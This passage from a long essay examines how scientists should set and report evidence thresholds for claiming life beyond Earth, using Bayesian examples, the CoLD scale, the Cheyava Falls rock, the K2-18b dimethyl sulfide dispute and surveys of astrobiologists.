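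A high standard for acceptance therefore works well only if scientists also talk openly about claims that have not met it. John has argued that sincerity, transparency and honesty, which we expect of individual experts, are not necessarily virtues in scientific institutions. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* defends all three. Secrecy would gain little in the case of Mars, since a team can say both that it has not established past life and how probable it thinks past life is.

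### Counting the same prior twice

Suppose two teams study rocks from different parts of Mars. Both start with a 10 percent prior for past life, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each team's posterior is 53 percent. If the two findings are independent, a reader should multiply the likelihood ratios to get 100 and apply that to the prior odds of 1 to 9, which gives a posterior of 92 percent.

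If she multiplies the teams' posterior odds instead, she gets 10/9 × 10/9, or 100 to 81, a probability of only 55 percent. Each team's 53 percent already includes the initial odds of 1 to 9, so she has counted those odds twice. The mistake grows with the number of teams. Five such findings should bring her to 99.99 percent, but multiplying posterior odds would leave her at 63 percent.

The same mistake can make a popular claim look established when nobody has found any evidence for it. Suppose two teams start out 90 percent confident in the claim and their experiments are uninformative, so both still report 90 percent. A reader who multiplied their odds of 9 to 1 would get 81 to 1, or about 99 percent.

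Authors can prevent both mistakes by reporting the likelihood ratio separately from their own prior. The astrobiologist went from 0.4 to 0.6 because of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If she writes a paper about that evidence, she can contribute only that ratio, because her readers have their own priors. Much of her confidence came from considerations that aren't in the paper, which partly explains why a referee may seem to require more evidence than she needed herself.

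However, even when the evidence is reported separately from the prior, anyone deciding whether to accept the claim still has to choose a prior or a range of priors. Likelihood ratios also depend on judgments, such as how often lifeless mud develops leopard spots, so a team that reports one should say what it assumed.

### Strevens's iron rule

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Iron Rule of Explanation* that modern science depends on a single rule, that scientists should try to settle every argument by empirical testing. To test two hypotheses against each other, they look for an experiment or observation with a possible outcome that one hypothesis, with its background assumptions, can explain and the other cannot. He calls the rule "a rule for doing rather than thinking". Scientists may believe what they like, for any reason, but in journals and conference talks they may argue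 only from tests. In *The Knowledge Machine*, he stresses that the rule excludes every other kind of persuasion, however well founded.

The benefit of a stricter standard is that ambitious people who can't win by eloquence have to collect data. Andrew Schally processed brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to obtain less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. According to Strevens, he kept going largely because he wanted to beat his rivals.

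In *The Drive for Objectivity*, Strevens uses Arthur Eddington's paper on the 1919 solar eclipse to show how private belief and published argument can differ. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight about twice as much as Newton's physics implied. Measurements from one telescope in Brazil roughly matched Einstein's prediction, while those from another gave almost exactly the Newtonian figure. Eddington, who badly wanted Einstein to be right, gave the second telescope's results practically no weight. Its photographs were out of focus, and he suggested that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. But the distortion would make the measurements misleading only if it had changed the scale of the images instead of just blurring them, and Eddington's paper gives no reason to think it had.

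Strevens thinks Eddington left out this step because it was only a personal judgment. Readers could supply their own and still use the data. Someone who thought the scale had changed would find strong support for Einstein in the paper, and someone who thought the images were merely blurred would find mixed evidence.

Eddington concluded that the results "can leave little doubt" about Einstein's prediction, but he left out his reasons. He would have helped readers more by stating what followed from each assumption about the mirror. Researchers who write about Martian rocks could do the same for unmeasured quantities, such as how hot the mud became.

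*Strevens on scientific explanation* discusses the objection that science could do almost as well without the rule if scientists rewarded all progress toward truth without bias. The reply, which seems right, is that this asks a great deal of people with a personal interest in the outcome. Scientists who disagree about how elegant a theory is may never convince each other, but they can usually agree on what another measurement would show.

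Strevens's rule tells scientists how to continue an argument, but it doesn't set a threshold, so someone still has to decide when the argument is over. General reasoning like Hanson's about shared rocks can help justify a mission to collect the Cheyava Falls core, but under the rule it can't replace the laboratory tests.

### What makes a claim extraordinary?

The best-known defense of a strict standard is the astronomer Carl Sagan's saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces its popularity to Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. Sagan was discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids, and he never defined "extraordinary".

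Earlier writers meant different things by "extraordinary". For the mathematician Laplace, an extraordinary event was an improbable one, such as drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. Marcello Truzzi, who demanded "extraordinary proof" before Sagan's book appeared, meant anything unexpected. David Hume, as Deming reads him, meant a claim that a huge body of existing evidence contradicts, such as a report that someone has risen from the dead. Deming prefers Hume's definition and objects to using the word against ideas that are merely new. Past life on Mars isn't extraordinary by that definition, because no large body of observations shows that ancient Mars was lifeless. Whether it is extraordinary by Laplace's definition depends on the prior.

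In an essay quoted in *What did Carl Sagan get wrong?*, the astrobiologist Sean McMahon also limits the saying to certain claims. He thinks a claim needs unusual evidence if it is highly improbable or if strong evidence seems to rule it out, but not if it is only counterintuitive.

On this reading, the saying is about low priors. The Skeptic's *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* (2024) imagines a man named Homer explaining why he is late. If Homer were always right about the cause, we could believe any explanation he gave. Because real reports are sometimes wrong, we need a better report to believe a less plausible story. The physician Steven Novella makes the same point in *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015). If your spouse brings the car home with a dented fender and some blood and brown hair on it, you will believe that it hit a deer. You would want more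 evidence that it hit a bigfoot, even if believing so would do you no harm.

The saying can also apply to a probable claim if wrongly accepting it would have serious consequences. An engineer may be 99 percent sure that a bridge is safe and still order another test before opening it to traffic. Her claim is ordinary, but she needs very strong evidence for it because people could die if it is false.

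In the earlier formula for the likelihood ratio a person needs, low priors and costly errors should each count once, low priors through the odds against the claim and costly errors through the cost ratio. Novella uses both when he warns that scientists who ignored priors would waste enormous resources on hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. Using both is legitimate because the expected waste depends on how likely a mistake is and how many resources it would waste.

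Trouble starts when someone raises the threshold because the claim is improbable. Suppose a referee thinks a false positive is 9 times as bad as a false negative, so her threshold is 90 percent. She works out the likelihood ratio she needs, then reflects that life on Mars is an extraordinary claim and multiplies her requirement by the odds against it again:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed, prior counted once | Likelihood ratio needed, prior counted twice |
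|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 81 | 729 |
| 1% | 891 | 88,209 |

With a 10 percent prior, she has raised her threshold from 90 to nearly 99 percent without identifying any new harm from a mistake. The less probable she thinks the claim is, the larger this unjustified increase becomes. She could have a separate reason for a stricter threshold, such as that a surprising claim might lead scientists to revise more of their other beliefs, so accepting it wrongly would do more damage. In that case, she should describe the damage instead of appealing to the low prior again.

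One of Novella's readers worried that a skeptic could also lower her prior after seeing the evidence, just enough to dismiss it. Novella replied that biases should average out when many scientists judge a question, but that helps only if their biases differ. Stating priors before the results arrive is a more direct safeguard.

### The hypothesis of last resort

Sagan and his coauthors also called life a "hypothesis of last resort", according to Scientific American. This is sensible advice about what to try first. Researchers can often test a known chemical reaction in a laboratory, so they should do that before proposing an organism that nobody has seen.

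Treating life as a last resort is a bad rule for deciding what to believe. Suppose the prior for life at some site is 10 percent, and life would leave a certain feature one time in five. The only known nonbiological explanation requires an event that had a one in a thousand chance of happening there. If there are no other explanations, the feature raises the probability of life to 96 percent. Someone following the rule would still have to favor the nonbiological explanation, because nobody has ruled it out.

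The rule of ranking life last is easier to defend once the calculation includes unconceived alternatives. If there is also a 1 percent chance that some undiscovered lifeless process would leave the feature, the probability of life falls from 96 to 67 percent. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes from an explicit estimate that other people can dispute, and ranking life last regardless of the numbers hides that estimate.

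### If life is ordinary

In 2026 several scientists told Scientific American that Sagan's sayings have made their field too cautious. Christopher House, who considers the first saying "kind of limiting", thinks colleagues "bend over backward" to find non-biological explanations and wants them to consider life just as rigorously and sincerely. Steven Benner, who thinks Viking probably found life, says that what counts as extraordinary depends on who is looking. Michael Wong, an astrobiologist at Carnegie Science, raises the possibility that life is "very ordinary", in which case scientists who search only for rare phenomena might miss common kinds of life and mistake unusual chemistry for organisms.

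Benner is right about low priors, because priors are personal and reasonable people have different ones. The prior calculated earlier, from the chance that life starts easily and the chance that life on Earth came from Mars, was 39 percent. Someone with that prior needs a likelihood ratio of about 155 to become 99 percent confident, while someone with a prior of 0.1 percent needs about 98,900. If the first person is right, the second is demanding a likelihood ratio more than 600 times larger than necessary.

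But 155 is still far more than the likelihood ratio for everything found on Mars so far, which might be between 2 and 10. A moderate prior removes most of the first reason for a high bar, but a false announcement would still do as much harm, other scientists would still use the claim as a premise, and most readers still couldn't check it. Amy Williams, who thinks the case for past life is getting stronger, still told Scientific American that anyone who announces it has "to be right".

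Wong's suggestion also makes life harder to confirm. If life is common and its traces look like ordinary chemistry, those traces are weak evidence of life, because ordinary chemistry would leave them too. Even in a universe full of life, most of its signs could have likelihood ratios close to 1.

House's demand for equal rigor is reasonable, though it doesn't require giving the microbial and chemical explanations the same probability. It could also count against life as well as for it. The likelihood ratio includes the probability that microbes would have left the spots, which deserves as much study as the probability that chemistry would have. Someone who proposes microbes should say what they lived on, what other traces they should have left, and why only some of the mudstones have spots.

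Morgan Cable, a planetary scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, suggests that if researchers studied many potential biosignatures and found that the non-biological explanations were all improbable or contradicted one another, they should at some point treat such explanations as the last resort. Contradictions would be especially strong evidence. Suppose one set of spots could form without life only if the region's groundwater had always been acidic, and another only if it had never been acidic. At least one set would need a different cause. That cause might still be a non-biological process nobody has thought of, but each new contradiction would make this less plausible. David Catling of the University of Washington agrees that the field needs quantitative methods, but says the data are still "kind of spotty".

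### The price of a strict standard

Wilholt points out that if scientists lowered the usual significance level from 5 to 1 percent, their results would be much more reliable, but they would have "dramatically fewer" of them. In the search for life on Mars, a stricter standard would mainly cause delay. Suppose Mars did have life, a discipline initially gives this a probability of 39 percent, and one independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 arrives every ten years. The probability rises to 86 percent after the first finding, 98.5 percent after the second and 99.8 percent after the third. A discipline with a 90 percent threshold would accept the claim after 20 years, and one with a 99 percent threshold after 30. The stricter discipline loses a decade of research on Martian biology, but it avoids accepting claims that are just over 90 percent probable, nearly one in ten of which would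 be false.

Strictness can also do harm when people need to act sooner. Ohnesorge describes studies that the manufacturers' association funded on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics. In one of them, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of his calculation of the death rate because only one study had linked them to the chemical. Requiring independent confirmation made the chemical look safer, and the industry's studies helped to prevent regulation.

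David Grinspoon of the Planetary Science Institute wonders whether people a century from now will decide that Viking found life on Mars "and we just didn't accept it for another 75 years". If so, the strict standard for accepting life would be only partly to blame. The Viking team also accepted the opposite claim, that present-day Mars is lifeless, and NASA stayed away from the surface for two decades. The discovery of perchlorate later undermined the team's grounds for that claim. Other people build on the claim that Mars is lifeless, too, so it should have to meet the same standard. Wilholt's distinction between a negative result and no result matters here because a team that reports no result gives nobody a reason to stop looking.

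## How do astrobiologists turn these ideas into rules for announcing life?

The Viking team might have done less harm if it had reported the limits of its evidence instead of concluding that present-day Mars was lifeless. Since 2021, astrobiologists have proposed several ways to report partial evidence. Green, Hoehler and colleagues argue in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (2021) that people usually expect a mission either to find life or to fail. They argue that this expectation makes useful early results look like failures, and that scientists lose public trust when a claimed discovery turns out to be wrong.

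### Seven levels

Green and colleagues proposed a seven-level scale called Confidence of Life Detection, or CoLD. They compare it to NASA's ratings of how close a technology is to being ready for spaceflight, and to the Torino scale, which tells the public how dangerous an approaching asteroid is. (The Martian examples below are invented.)

| Level | What scientists must do | Example for a spotted Martian mudstone |
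|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a signal that life can produce | A rover finds spots like those that microbes can leave on Earth |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | The carbon in the rock did not come from the rover |
| 3 | Show or predict that life could produce the signal in that environment | The mud was wet and contained something microbes could live on |
| 4 | Show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there | No known source of sulfide fits the rock's history |
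| 5 | Detect another, independent signal of life | A laboratory finds molecules in the rock that chemistry alone rarely makes |
| 6 | Rule out explanations that others propose after the announcement | Critics suggest new reactions, and later measurements exclude them |
| 7 | Observe, in independent follow-up work, something that the biological explanation predicts | Another mission finds the expected traces elsewhere on Mars |

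A claim can move down the scale as well as up, for instance if someone later finds contamination. Green and colleagues suggested Level 3 for the Allan Hills meteorite, because the 1996 team had found features that life can produce, ruled out contamination and shown that a biological explanation fitted the conditions in which the features formed. Green's group also expected evidence from Perseverance's own instruments to reach Level 3. Evidence from returned samples could reach Level 6 or higher, but Level 7 might require a search elsewhere on Mars. When NASA announced the scale, the group hoped scientists would state a level in their papers and journalists would use it to set the public's expectations.

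### Five questions instead of a ladder

Green and colleagues offered the scale only to start a discussion, and in July 2021 a workshop of 125 people met online to continue it. Their *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* replaces the seven levels with five questions:

1. Is the signal real, or could it come from noise or a fault in the measurement or analysis?
2. Have scientists identified it correctly and ruled out contamination and other look-alikes?
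3. Could something other than life have produced it there?
4. Would life be likely to produce it in that environment?
5. Does independent evidence support either explanation?

The first two questions concern detection and the other three concern interpretation. The participants didn't want to fix the order of the questions, because one measurement can bear on several of them and a new result can send researchers back to an earlier one. Green and colleagues had themselves reversed two levels of their scale in their Perseverance example, putting the testing of newly proposed explanations at Level 5 and additional lines of evidence at Level 6.

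The workshop advised scientists to be fairly sure of the first two answers before putting much effort into the other three, which may require specialists from many more fields or even new missions. It also advised them to test life as an explanation in its own right rather than as a last resort, much as Christopher House has asked of his colleagues.

Without a ladder, however, scientists have no single answer to how sure they are. The workshop left a numerical scale to later work and set no standard for any particular measurement. An outside review, the National Academies' *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022), found the five questions clear and valuable but expected most claims to stay between the first and second. A claim could remain there for years while researchers made small advances that the framework didn't register, and the public might tire of hearing about it.

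### How much does Level 4 establish?

Scientists reach Level 4 by showing that every known non-biological source is implausible. Vickers and colleagues object that reaching Level 4 can justify very high or very low confidence, depending on how thoroughly scientists have looked for such sources.

Two claims at Level 4 can leave a person with very different confidence in life. As in the earlier examples, someone with a 10 percent prior could end up 99 percent confident if an undiscovered lifeless process had one chance in a thousand of leaving the sign, but only 18 percent confident if it had one chance in two.

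Levels 5 and 6 partly make up for this, because a second sign of life would also need a non-biological explanation, and critics have time to think of one. But Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues, in *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*, point out that the gap between Levels 4 and 7 may be very large or very small, and a reader can't tell which from the level alone.

### Copying the climate panel

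Vickers and colleagues propose that astrobiologists borrow a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used in its reports for more than 20 years. A committee would rate the evidence from limited to robust, and separately rate how much experts agree. Together, the two ratings give a level of confidence from low to very high. The climate panel adds a probability only when the evidence and agreement are good enough to support one, so it can report low confidence without inventing a number.

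The committee would leave its confidence in a new claim undefined, because other experts would not yet have had time to agree or disagree. Vickers and colleagues consider this an advantage, since "It's too early to say" is sometimes the right answer. In their example, confidence in the Greenland stromatolites would have been undefined when Nutman's team announced them in 2016, and low after Allwood's team proposed a non-biological explanation. Confidence in the Allan Hills meteorite would have started low and fallen in steps to extremely low.

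The committee would rely on cautious experts to withhold agreement when researchers had not looked hard enough for non-biological causes, rather than list unconceived alternatives or estimate their probability. This approach works only if enough experts are cautious. Vickers and colleagues admit that the community might tend to be overconfident, and suggest that scientists work more with historians and philosophers who know how earlier claims failed.

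Experts can also agree on a wrong conclusion for a long time. For three decades after Viking, most experts would probably have agreed that its soil samples contained no organic matter, because nobody had thought of perchlorate, and a committee would have rated that conclusion highly. Rating agreement separately still helps readers see when one team's confidence is not widely shared, but agreement is weaker evidence if all the experts depend on the same instrument.

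### Fewer false positives or more discoveries?

Arthur and colleagues translate the seven levels into probabilities. At Level 1 the signal may still be a measurement error, and at Level 2 that possibility is negligible. Level 3 requires only that the probability of life producing the signal be above zero. At Level 4 the probability of a false positive must be below a limit, α₁. Level 5 adds a second sign that is independent of the first. Oxygen and ozone would be a poor pair, because ozone is expected on a planet that has oxygen. At Level 6 the probability that all the signs together are a false positive must be below a much smaller limit, α₂. Level 7 requires an observation that would be almost certain if the biological explanation were right.

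Arthur and colleagues don't give values for α₁ or α₂. They think numbers for a single planet would be somewhat contrived, and expect scientists to settle such cases by consensus.

A limit on false positives also doesn't guarantee that life is probable. In their formula, the probability of a false positive is the chance that a planet is lifeless but shows the sign. Suppose the prior for life on Venus is one in a million, life there would certainly make phosphine, and lifeless chemistry has a one in a thousand chance of making it. The probability of a false positive is then about 0.1 percent, well below a limit of, say, 1 percent. But if phosphine were found, the probability of life would still be only about 0.1 percent, because a true positive was far less likely than a false one.

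For planets around other stars, Arthur and colleagues argue that reducing false positives matters more than detecting more of the inhabited planets. Suppose astronomers survey 1,000 planets, of which 100 have life. They look for a sign that appears on 90 of the inhabited planets and 180 of the lifeless ones, so a planet with the sign has a 33 percent chance of being inhabited. If the sign appeared on all 100 inhabited planets and the same 180 lifeless ones, that chance would rise only to 36 percent. A stricter sign, found on only 30 inhabited planets and 9 lifeless ones, would raise it to 77 percent.

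The stricter search misses 70 inhabited planets. Arthur and colleagues accept those misses because there are so many planets to examine, and because one confirmed case would teach astronomers how to find the others. They don't apply this argument to the solar system, which has few places to look, and they want scientists searching there to be "extremely thorough in avoiding false negatives".

Green and colleagues distinguish inclusive measurements, which miss few signs of life but may not be conclusive, from stringent ones, which rarely give false positives but may miss some life. A rover team could use inclusive measurements to choose rocks for return to Earth, then wait for stringent ones before claiming to have found life.

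### What counts as a biosignature?

Scientists also disagree about what "biosignature" means. Gillen and colleagues found that existing definitions range from anything that provides evidence of life to something that only life could have made. Under the weakest definitions, Percival Lowell could have called the canals he reported on Mars biosignatures. Scientists could almost never use the word under the strongest definitions, because they would have to rule out causes nobody has thought of.

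Gillen and colleagues propose a definition between these extremes. Something that life could explain starts as a potential biosignature and becomes a biosignature once scientists have reasonably explored and ruled out non-biological causes. Whether they have done so reasonably depends on how much time and attention researchers have given those causes and whether most experts agree that the causes have been ruled out.

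Petroleum on Earth passes this test. Some scientists argued into the late twentieth century that most of it formed deep underground without life, but researchers have since traced how buried organisms turn into oil. The Greenland stromatolites are only a potential biosignature. Gillen and colleagues judge that the Allan Hills meteorite is neither a biosignature nor a potential one, because scientists already knew of plausible non-biological causes in 1996 and had not ruled them out.

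Under this definition, even a full biosignature would not establish life. Gillen and colleagues reject statements such as "70 percent certain" for biosignatures because they imply that scientists have explored every possible cause. This objection seems too strict for a personal degree of belief, which can include a guess about undiscovered causes, but it is a fair warning against publishing such a number as a measurement.

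### Rating the Cheyava Falls mudstone

NASA called the Martian rock Cheyava Falls an example of "Step One: Detect possible signal" on the CoLD scale, in a caption that Clarksville Online reprinted. NASA issued that rating before the main paper on the rock appeared in September 2025 and does not appear to have published a newer one. Big Think also unofficially puts the rock at Level 1, along with the Viking results.

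One could argue for Level 3. Contamination from the rover could not have made nodules that grew inside ancient mud, and microbes on Earth can produce the same minerals in wet, cool mud. Perseverance has also detected organic matter hundreds of times in two mudstones (Gohd, 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*), so measurement error is an unlikely explanation for the carbon.

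Level 4 is out of reach for now. As Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) reported in June, scientists still can't rule out non-living chemistry. On the workshop's first two questions, the signal is real and the team has identified the minerals fairly well, though the greigite less securely than the rest. The third question, about lifeless causes, remains open. The organic carbon does little to answer the fifth, because both the biological and non-biological explanations need it. The team's phrase, "potential biosignature", fits the definition that Gillen and colleagues propose.

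### The dispute over K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth, in the habitable zone of a small red star. In 2025 the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported possible dimethyl sulfide, or the related dimethyl disulfide, in its atmosphere. On Earth, most dimethyl sulfide comes from living things, much of it from marine plankton. The team's evidence came from James Webb Space Telescope observations of starlight that had passed through the planet's atmosphere, and its statistical significance was about three sigma.

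Other astronomers questioned whether the telescope had detected the molecule. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes several of their objections. One analysis found no significant features in the data, so a flat line was an acceptable fit. Others found that simple hydrocarbons such as propyne or ethane could explain the features. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) cites a further reanalysis that confirmed methane but found no statistically significant evidence of dimethyl sulfide.

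The original result corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 20, while one later analysis gave dimethyl sulfide a factor of only 1.3. For someone who starts with a 10 percent probability that the atmosphere contains the molecule, a factor of 20 raises it to 69 percent and a factor of 1.3 raises it to 13 percent. If they also think the molecule, if present, would have a one in ten chance of coming from life, their probability of life from this evidence is about 7 percent with the first factor and 1 percent with the second. Arthur and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake a small chance of measurement error for a high probability of life.

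In September 2026, Madhusudhan's group replied to some of the objections. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, reasoned that an instrument fault should produce similar signals in the spectra of many planets. They searched the spectra of ten planets for more than 150 molecules and found hints of complex ones on three, all of them temperate planets like K2-18b. They found none on the other seven and concluded that the signals probably come from real molecules.

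This is a sensible test, and it reduces the likelihood of a fault that affects every observation. But three planets is a small sample, earlier studies favored different molecules on each, and the telescope had observed only one transit of each planet with this instrument. Binet and colleagues agree that astronomers need more observations to identify the molecules and learn whether life made them. If their survey is right, the answer to the workshop's first question is probably yes, and the dispute is now about the second. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes the statistical evidence for dimethyl sulfide as highly disputed, and scientists also disagree about whether K2-18b has an ocean.

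Binet and colleagues also note that astronomers inferred silicate clouds on a hot giant planet, WASP-17b, from a signal of only 2.6 sigma, and that the same doubts apply to that result. They are right that noise doesn't depend on how exciting a molecule is, but scientists can reasonably demand more evidence for dimethyl sulfide if they think it is less likely to be present than silicate clouds or that a false report of it would do more harm.

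No agency appears to have given K2-18b an official level. It has not securely reached Level 1, since nobody knows whether the signal comes from a molecule that life produces. Some theorists are already studying the third question, whether dimethyl sulfide could form there without life. The workshop would have preferred to settle the detection first, but these calculations cost far less than a mission and will be useful if astronomers identify the molecule on any planet.

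### A threshold or a common language?

Two scientists could independently apply any of these rules to the same evidence and reach different answers, because the rules depend on words such as "implausible", "adequately" and "reasonably", or on limits that nobody has specified. Arthur and colleagues think that phosphine on Venus arguably passes Level 4. Gillen and colleagues would not call it even a potential biosignature, because scientists still dispute whether it is there. The Allan Hills meteorite can be placed at Level 3, although almost nobody now thinks it contains traces of life, while NASA placed Cheyava Falls at Level 1.

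The levels are therefore more useful for identifying what evidence is missing, and should not be read as degrees of belief. For K2-18b, astronomers need more telescope time to identify a molecule. For Cheyava Falls, even identifying the minerals perfectly would not settle how they formed, so scientists need the core and better experiments on lifeless mud. An article in The Conversation by members of Vickers's group explains that more precise language would help because "it might be aliens" can describe something extraordinarily unlikely, while "it might snow today" usually describes something fairly probable.

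The National Academies consider a shared framework useful for this purpose but say it should never be mandatory, because it could keep newcomers out of the field. They also oppose formal vetting before scientists talk to the media, which they think would conflict with ordinary peer review and discourage less established researchers. These are good reasons to let anyone publish a potential biosignature, but weaker reasons to let each team decide when to announce that it has found life, because other scientists and the public would then have to guess what standard the team had used.

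A journal could build a threshold from the existing rules, for example by requiring a claim to reach Level 6 and its authors to estimate the probability of an undiscovered nonliving cause. With a prior of 10 percent and a threshold of 99 percent, that probability would have to be below about one in 900, even if life were certain to leave the sign. The editors would still have to choose the 99 percent threshold by judging how much worse it would be to announce life that never existed than to miss life that did.

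## What do astrobiologists believe, and what may they do with a belief that is not established?

A journal's threshold determines what it will print, but authors and readers still have their own opinions. Researchers have polled astrobiologists about life beyond Earth several times since 2020. Most respondents thought life probably exists somewhere, and few thought anyone had found it.

### Life somewhere in the universe

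For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed 1,176 astrobiologists in February 2024 and received 521 replies. They asked how strongly each person agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist somewhere beyond Earth. 86.6 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 11.5 percent were neutral, and fewer than 2 percent disagreed. In later surveys, 67.4 percent agreed that organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria are likely to exist beyond Earth, and 58.2 percent agreed that organisms at least as intelligent as humans are.

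Of 534 scientists in other fields, 88.4 percent also agreed that basic life is likely, which suggests that astrobiologists' agreement is not just a result of optimists choosing the field. The main difference was that 2.4 percent of the scientists in other fields strongly disagreed, compared with 0.4 percent of the astrobiologists.

Someone can agree with the statement while thinking life is extremely unlikely on any particular planet. Vickers imagines a universe with 100 billion billion habitable worlds, on each of which life has one chance in a billion billion of starting. Someone who believed those figures should expect life on about 100 worlds, and so agree that life is likely to exist somewhere, but would give a separate origin of life on Mars practically no chance. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the 86.6 percent about astrobiologists' priors for Mars.

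Vickers also calculates agreement without the 60 neutral answers, which raises it to 451 out of 461, or 97.8 percent. He excludes them because "neutral" is a safe choice that can't turn out to be wrong. But some of those 60 people presumably thought the evidence was too weak to support an answer, and excluding them removes a real opinion. He recommends publishing both figures, which seems right.

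Vickers and his coauthors conclude that this consensus justifies at least moderate confidence, though they don't treat it as proof. They use the climate panel's method of rating agreement and evidence separately. When an anonymous reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero, they replied that indirect evidence counts too, and that a group at an astrobiology center in Edinburgh had scored the evidence at 7 out of 10 after about 20 minutes of discussion. That group was very small, with only four people. The hundreds of scientists who agreed were mostly reasoning from the same few facts, such as how common habitable environments are, so their agreement adds little to those facts.

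### Life on K2-18b and in the Cheyava Falls rock

After the two announcements of 2025, researchers could ask astrobiologists a more specific question. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, describes two surveys, each emailed to 1,270 astrobiologists. The first was sent eight days after the claim of dimethyl sulfide in the atmosphere of K2-18b and contained the statement that scientists have "probably found" life on the planet. The second was sent in September, 13 days after NASA's announcement about Cheyava Falls, and contained the statement that scientists have "probably discovered" ancient life in the rock.

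| Answer | K2-18b (496 replies) | Cheyava Falls (424 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Respondents were clearly more open to the Martian claim, but the biggest change was a fall in strong disagreement, and the neutral group grew more than the two agreeing groups combined. Vickers and colleagues infer that astrobiologists soften a rejection fairly easily but hesitate to endorse a claim until the evidence is very strong. They couldn't track individuals between surveys, so they don't know how each person's answer changed. About 61 percent of those emailed didn't answer the first survey and 67 percent didn't answer the second, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

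To compare the two claims, Vickers and colleagues converted the answers into degrees of belief, counting "strongly disagree" as 5 percent, "disagree" as 25, "neutral" as 50, "agree" as 75 and "strongly agree" as 95. The averages were 28.4 percent for the planet K2-18b and 40.8 percent for the rock Cheyava Falls. Three other conversions gave averages between 25.5 and 34.3 percent for K2-18b and between 39.4 and 43.8 percent for Cheyava Falls.

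All of these conversions count a neutral answer as 50 percent, so comparing them doesn't test that assumption, which is the most doubtful one. Vickers (2026), in *Could it be aliens?*, says that a neutral scientist may have an intermediate degree of belief, may find the evidence inconclusive, or may think the claim too speculative to judge. If we leave out the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20 percent for K2-18b and 35 percent for Cheyava Falls. If we keep them but suppose that neutral respondents thought life in the Cheyava Falls rock was 10 percent likely, the average for the rock is 25 percent. The Martian claim still has the higher average if we treat neutral answers the same way for both claims, but nobody should quote 40.8 percent as the field's probability.

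The wording is also a problem. Someone who is certain that the spots have a 30 percent chance of being biological should strongly disagree that scientists have "probably" discovered life, but the conversion would record her estimate as 5 percent. Someone else might think there is a 70 percent chance that microbes made the spots and still disagree, because she uses "discovered" only for what scientists have established. The survey therefore mixes belief with acceptance. Two questions would separate them: how probable is it that life made these spots, and should the field now treat that as settled?

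Our astrobiologist couldn't answer either question with her 0.6, which is her probability that Mars ever had life. She could think that Mars once had life and that ordinary chemistry made these particular spots. Similarly, a scientist who agreed in 2024 that life probably exists somewhere could strongly disagree in 2025 that anyone had found it. So the drop from 86.6 percent agreement to 15.1 percent doesn't show that astrobiologists changed their minds or contradicted themselves.

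### Before and after phosphine

Bains and Petkowski (2021), in *Astrobiologists are rational but not Bayesian*, came closer to measuring how astrobiologists update their beliefs. Before and after the 2020 report of phosphine on Venus, they asked how likely life was on Venus, Mars and three icy moons of Saturn and Jupiter (Titan, Europa and Enceladus). Confidence in life on Venus rose by a small but statistically significant amount, though Venus still ranked last of the five. Respondents also tended to be optimistic or pessimistic about life on all the worlds, but one group particularly favored the icy moons.

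Bains and Petkowski compared the change with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for two doubts: whether astronomers had interpreted the signal correctly, and whether life could have made phosphine on Venus. A simple formula of this kind starts with the chance, a, that phosphine is really there, and the chance, f, that astronomers would report it if it were not. If they never miss it, the probability of a report is

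a + (1 − a)f

The likelihood ratio is its value for a Venus with life divided by its value for a lifeless one. In the earlier phosphine example, a person with a 1 percent prior rose to about 50 percent, but only because she took the detection to be certain. If f is 10 percent, the report raises her probability of life to only 8.5 percent. If she also thinks life on Venus would have just a 10 percent chance of producing phosphine, her probability rises from 1 to 1.7 percent. (These figures are invented.)

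Bains and Petkowski conclude that the community showed rational restraint about an unexpected and tentative detection, but that its changing expectations don't fit a Bayesian model. The restraint was reasonable, but the claim about the Bayesian model is harder to support, because Bayes' rule requires anyone with enough doubt about the signal to raise their expectations only slightly, as in the example.

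Two anonymous samples also can't show how any one person changed her mind. Suppose 100 people answered a first survey, and 10 of them gave life on Venus a probability of 50 percent while the rest gave it 5 percent, for an average of 9.5 percent. If all 10 enthusiasts but only 60 of the others answered a second survey, the average would rise to 11.4 percent without anyone having changed her mind. A test of statistical significance allows for chance differences between samples, but not for enthusiasts being more willing to reply.

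Even if the same people had answered both times, their average need not follow Bayes' rule. Take one person with a prior of 1 percent and another with 50 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should move them to 9 and 91 percent, so their average goes from 25.5 to 50 percent. But someone who applied Bayes' rule to the average would expect 77 percent, and might wrongly conclude that the two had underreacted, when both had updated correctly. A fairer test would ask each person for her prior and her estimate of each quantity in the formula, and then for her posterior.

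### Betting, campaigning and choosing what to study

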